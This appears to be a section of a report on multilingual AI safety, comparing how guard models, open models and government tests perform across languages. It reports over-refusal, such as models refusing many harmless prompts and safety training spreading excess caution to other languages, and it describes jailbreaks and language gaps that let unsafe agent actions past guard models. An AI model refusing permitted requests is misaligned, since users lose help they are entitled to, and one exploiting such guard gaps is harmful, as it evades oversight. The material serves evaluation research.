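OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful prompts might be flagged partway through a test, which would make the languages tested last look safer than those tested first.

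Filters can reverse the order of languages completely. If a filter checks the model's answers, the share of harmful answers that reach the user is

final rate = model's rate × share of harmful answers that the filter misses

The guard model HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Suppose a developer used it to filter a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 4% in Hindi. After filtering, the rates would be 0.46% in English and 0.89% in Hindi, so the finished product would be weaker in Hindi even though the model itself was weaker in English. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran the tests described above without their production filters, so those results apply only to the models, not to the complete products.

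### Guard models in five languages

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) measured how much the user's language affects guards that supervise AI agents, which can act for a user, for example by sending a payment. The guard reads the user's request and the agent's record so far, then allows or blocks each proposed action. The study used 1,220 proposed actions, 868 labeled safe and 352 unsafe. The researchers translated only the user's request, so if a guard changed its verdict, the language was the likely cause.

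Guards sometimes change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so the researchers also made a version of the English request with only the spacing changed. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed after translation than after the spacing change, in percentage points.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
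| Four small models built as agent guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Larger open models, up to 30 billion parameters | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Strongest commercial and open models | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 (Gemini only) | under 0.5 (Gemini only) |

The small guards, all with fewer than 13 billion parameters, were less consistent in rarer languages. The models built specifically as agent guards were the least consistent, perhaps because their developers had trained and tested them in English.

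Translation can change a guard's verdicts without making them worse. ShieldAgent, one of the purpose-built guards, changed its verdict most often but wrongly blocked fewer safe actions after translation. Among the guards that did get worse, the type of error tended to depend on size. Nemotron 3.5, with 30 billion parameters, blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe actions when the request was in Amharic. The smaller Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe ones. Every significant fall in the share of unsafe actions caught was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A developer that uses a small guard to save money may therefore let more harmful actions through in Amharic, while one with a mid-sized guard mostly frustrates Amharic-speaking users by blocking safe actions.

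The strongest guards' stability across languages is less impressive than it looks. Of these guards, the researchers tested only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Swahili and Amharic, and it gave exactly the same verdicts when they hid the user's request. Gemini apparently judged the actions without relying on the request, so translating the request couldn't change its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in French, German or Turkish, but this doesn't show how it would do in rarer languages.

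The average changes are also small and come mostly from a few long requests. Translating one request into Turkish made a guard called TS-Guard block 92% of the associated actions, up from 12%. The test has only 58 different requests, so a few unusual ones can strongly affect the averages.

In one respect, these guards' task was easier than a chat filter's, because the actions and records they judged stayed in English, while a chat filter has to judge text in Amharic. Larger models may do better at this because they have learned more Amharic. If so, a weakness in a developer's filter would come partly from the filter's pretraining, not the chatbot's.

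### Two versions of Apertus

Successive versions of an open model probably provide the best natural experiment available, because outsiders can download them and run the same tests on each. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with the two 8B versions of Apertus.

| Test | Apertus 8B (%) | Apertus 1.5 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, original English HarmBench prompts | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, translated prompts | 10.1 | 1.9 |
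| Harmful answers, localised prompts | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Harmful answers, localised prompts with a jailbreak added | 31.8 | 24.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused, all languages | 10.2 | 25.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Accuracy, general knowledge (MMLU) | 61.6 | 70.2 |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 80.2 |

The Apertus developers changed both pretraining and later training, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered. The new version is also more capable, scoring higher in general knowledge and mathematics, which might help it recognise harmful requests. But Neuwinger and colleagues lowered the older version's rate just as far with their own safety training, so an improvement this large didn't require new pretraining.

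The over-refusal results also point to safety training. On OR-Bench, an English test, the older Apertus refused more than 80% of prompts, and the new version refused about the same share. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge considered about 20% of these prompts harmful, so an ideal model would still refuse some of them. Across the languages in the HarmBench test, however, the new version refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as the older one. A likely explanation is that Apertus was already too cautious in English and that the new training spread this caution to other languages.

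The new version also loses much of its added safety when testers use jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in the table are standard texts that testers add to a request, and with them the new version still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of prompts. It refused only 8.7% of harmless prompts containing the same kind of text, so these texts seem to weaken refusals in general.

### Two sizes of Llama

Meta's two Llama 3.1 chat models have different safety gaps between languages. If a developer's policies determined which languages were weak, all its models of the same generation should have similar gaps. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that received harmful answers in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, before any retraining.

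| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 34.55 | 5.64 |
| Slovenian | 33.65 | 7.43 |
| Lithuanian | 15.40 | 4.93 |
| Czech | 12.95 | 2.79 |
| Slovak | 12.15 | 2.43 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| German | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| English | 0.60 | 3.29 |

Model size made a very large difference in Slovenian and Latvian. Meta may have given the two models somewhat different safety training, but a different policy towards Slovenian seems unlikely to explain a gap of 26 percentage points. The larger model may have learned more Slovenian from similar text, making it better able to apply in Slovenian what it learned about refusal in other languages. If so, a language's share of the pretraining data would matter less than how much of the language the model learned.

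The order of the languages changed less. Latvian, Slovenian and Lithuanian were the three weakest languages at both model sizes, which could reflect scarce pretraining text, neglect in Meta's safety work or both. English moved the most, from the safest of the paper's twelve languages in the small model to a tie with Polish for fourth weakest in the large one.

The 8B and 70B columns may not come from exactly the same test. The paper describes 1,400 test questions per language, which fits the 70B percentages, but the 8B percentages all match whole numbers out of 2,000. Different questions could explain the small reversal in English but are unlikely to explain the large gap in Slovenian.

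Other developers' models also vary by size. The two sizes of Qwen2.5 that Atil and colleagues tested had different weakest languages. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, the two original Apertus models were equally safe on the English HarmBench prompts, but localised prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on the 8B model and 6.0% on the 70B one. Developers such as Alibaba and Meta may therefore have no single weakest language across their models, although Zhang and colleagues found patterns by developer in larger commercial models.

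### The cost of refusing more

A developer can make a model safer in every language by making it refuse more. Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often models also refuse harmless prompts, using "twins" built from the same templates as their harmful prompts. The first three columns of results show the percentage of twins each model refused, and the last shows harmful answers to localised prompts with an added jailbreak.

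| Model | HarmBench twins refused | WildGuardMix twins refused | HarmBench twins refused, with added jailbreak | Harmful answers, with added jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31.8 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5 | 17.0 | 31.1 | under 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 12.8 | 26.6 | 10.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.6 | 6.1 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.9 |

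GPT-OSS, from OpenAI, was almost perfectly safe but refused 32% to 45% of the ordinary twins. The models that refused the fewest harmless prompts with jailbreaks also tended to be the easiest to jailbreak, but a model didn't have to refuse more harmless prompts to be safer. Olmo refused slightly more of the harmless prompts with jailbreaks than Gemma did and still gave eight times as many harmful answers. Qwen3.5 was as safe as GPT-OSS and refused far fewer harmless prompts. Some over-refusal thus depends on how well the developer trained the model, as well as how cautious it wanted the model to be.

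Reaching the same level of safety may mean refusing more harmless requests in some languages. In an invented example, a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above 2. Within each language, the scores of harmful requests and of harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two curves are further apart in English than in Korean.

| | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Refuse above | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
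|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Korean | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Korean, made as safe as English | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 50.0 |

With the same threshold, Korean speakers get more harmful answers and more needless refusals than English speakers. To answer as few harmful requests in Korean as in English, the model would have to refuse half of the harmless Korean ones. Wang and colleagues measured an overlap between harmful and harmless prompts inside real models, which could have this effect.

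Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They compared each model with a version whose refusals had been stripped out, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each language they calculated

safety cost = probability that a judge finds the stripped version's answer more helpful

and compared it with the cost in English. The languages were Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 100 prompts per language from each of three test sets. They measured the benefit of safety training separately, as the fall in unsafe answers on MultiJail.

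Safety training caused more refusals of harmless prompts in most languages than in English, and in many of these languages it also improved safety less. In Chinese, it improved safety almost as much as in English but usually caused more of these refusals. Qwen3's safety training caused few of them in some languages only because it had little effect there. A developer that measured only refusals of harmless prompts could mistake this for good calibration.

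Refusals accounted for only part of the loss in answer quality. On two of the three test sets, the two versions refused harmless prompts about equally often, yet the judge still preferred the stripped version's answers more often outside English, and those answers tended to include more practical detail. Counting refusals would miss this loss of detail, as well as any loss of detail that makes a harmful answer less dangerous.

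These comparisons depend on removing the model's refusals without changing anything else. Removing them might damage the model's ability in some languages more than in others, though damage outside English would make the model's answers there worse and so hide some of the effect of refusals. Differences in how the judge scores each language are harder to rule out.

Official support is difficult to interpret, as the results for Thai show. Thai is the only language in this group that Llama 3.3 officially supports, and the model benefited slightly more from safety training in it, as the pipeline explanation predicts. Yoon and colleagues suggest that targeted work also reduces the safety cost, but they describe that cost as slightly higher in Thai. Even consistent results for one language wouldn't settle the matter.

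### Joint testing by government institutes

Governments have also tested whether safeguards hold across languages. Institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, February 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in detail but calls the models only A and B.

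The institutes tested whether models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, or violations of privacy and intellectual property, and whether they resisted jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the judge model's verdicts. The main measure was the share of acceptable answers, meaning those that were relevant and didn't enable harm. Some prompts were harmless, so the share of unacceptable answers isn't an attack success rate.

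On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Scores in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models did worst at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japanese has far more web text than Kiswahili, so the amount of text available in a language doesn't alone explain these results.

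The two models differed most in Kiswahili, by up to 31 percentage points depending on the type of harm. This fits the idea that developers' choices matter, but Google and Mistral also used different pretraining data. One model officially supported French, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin Chinese, among other languages, while the other listed only English. Because Vij and colleagues don't identify Models A and B, outsiders can't use the results to check whether official support was associated with better safety.

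Both models often replied in a language other than the prompt's, which makes the comparison harder. Model B answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Unacceptable answers were no more common for Cantonese prompts than for English ones. The Cantonese tests may therefore have measured safety partly in English and Mandarin, much as language switching affected the small Llama models.

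The type of attack sometimes mattered more than the language. In French, both models responded acceptably to more than 90% of one kind of jailbreak but only about 20% of another. A developer whose red team tested mostly the first kind would think French was safe.

People and the judge model disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The judge often rated answers as acceptable when they began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Human review corrected many of these mistakes, but in some languages, including Farsi, one person made all the judgements. The main results also come from a single run in each language.

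English was not the safest language for privacy prompts. The share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points below that of the best language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. The English answers often opened with a warning but then gave information that could help someone invade another person's privacy. A model that writes more detailed answers in English could be least safe in English for this kind of request, even if English is its safest language overall.
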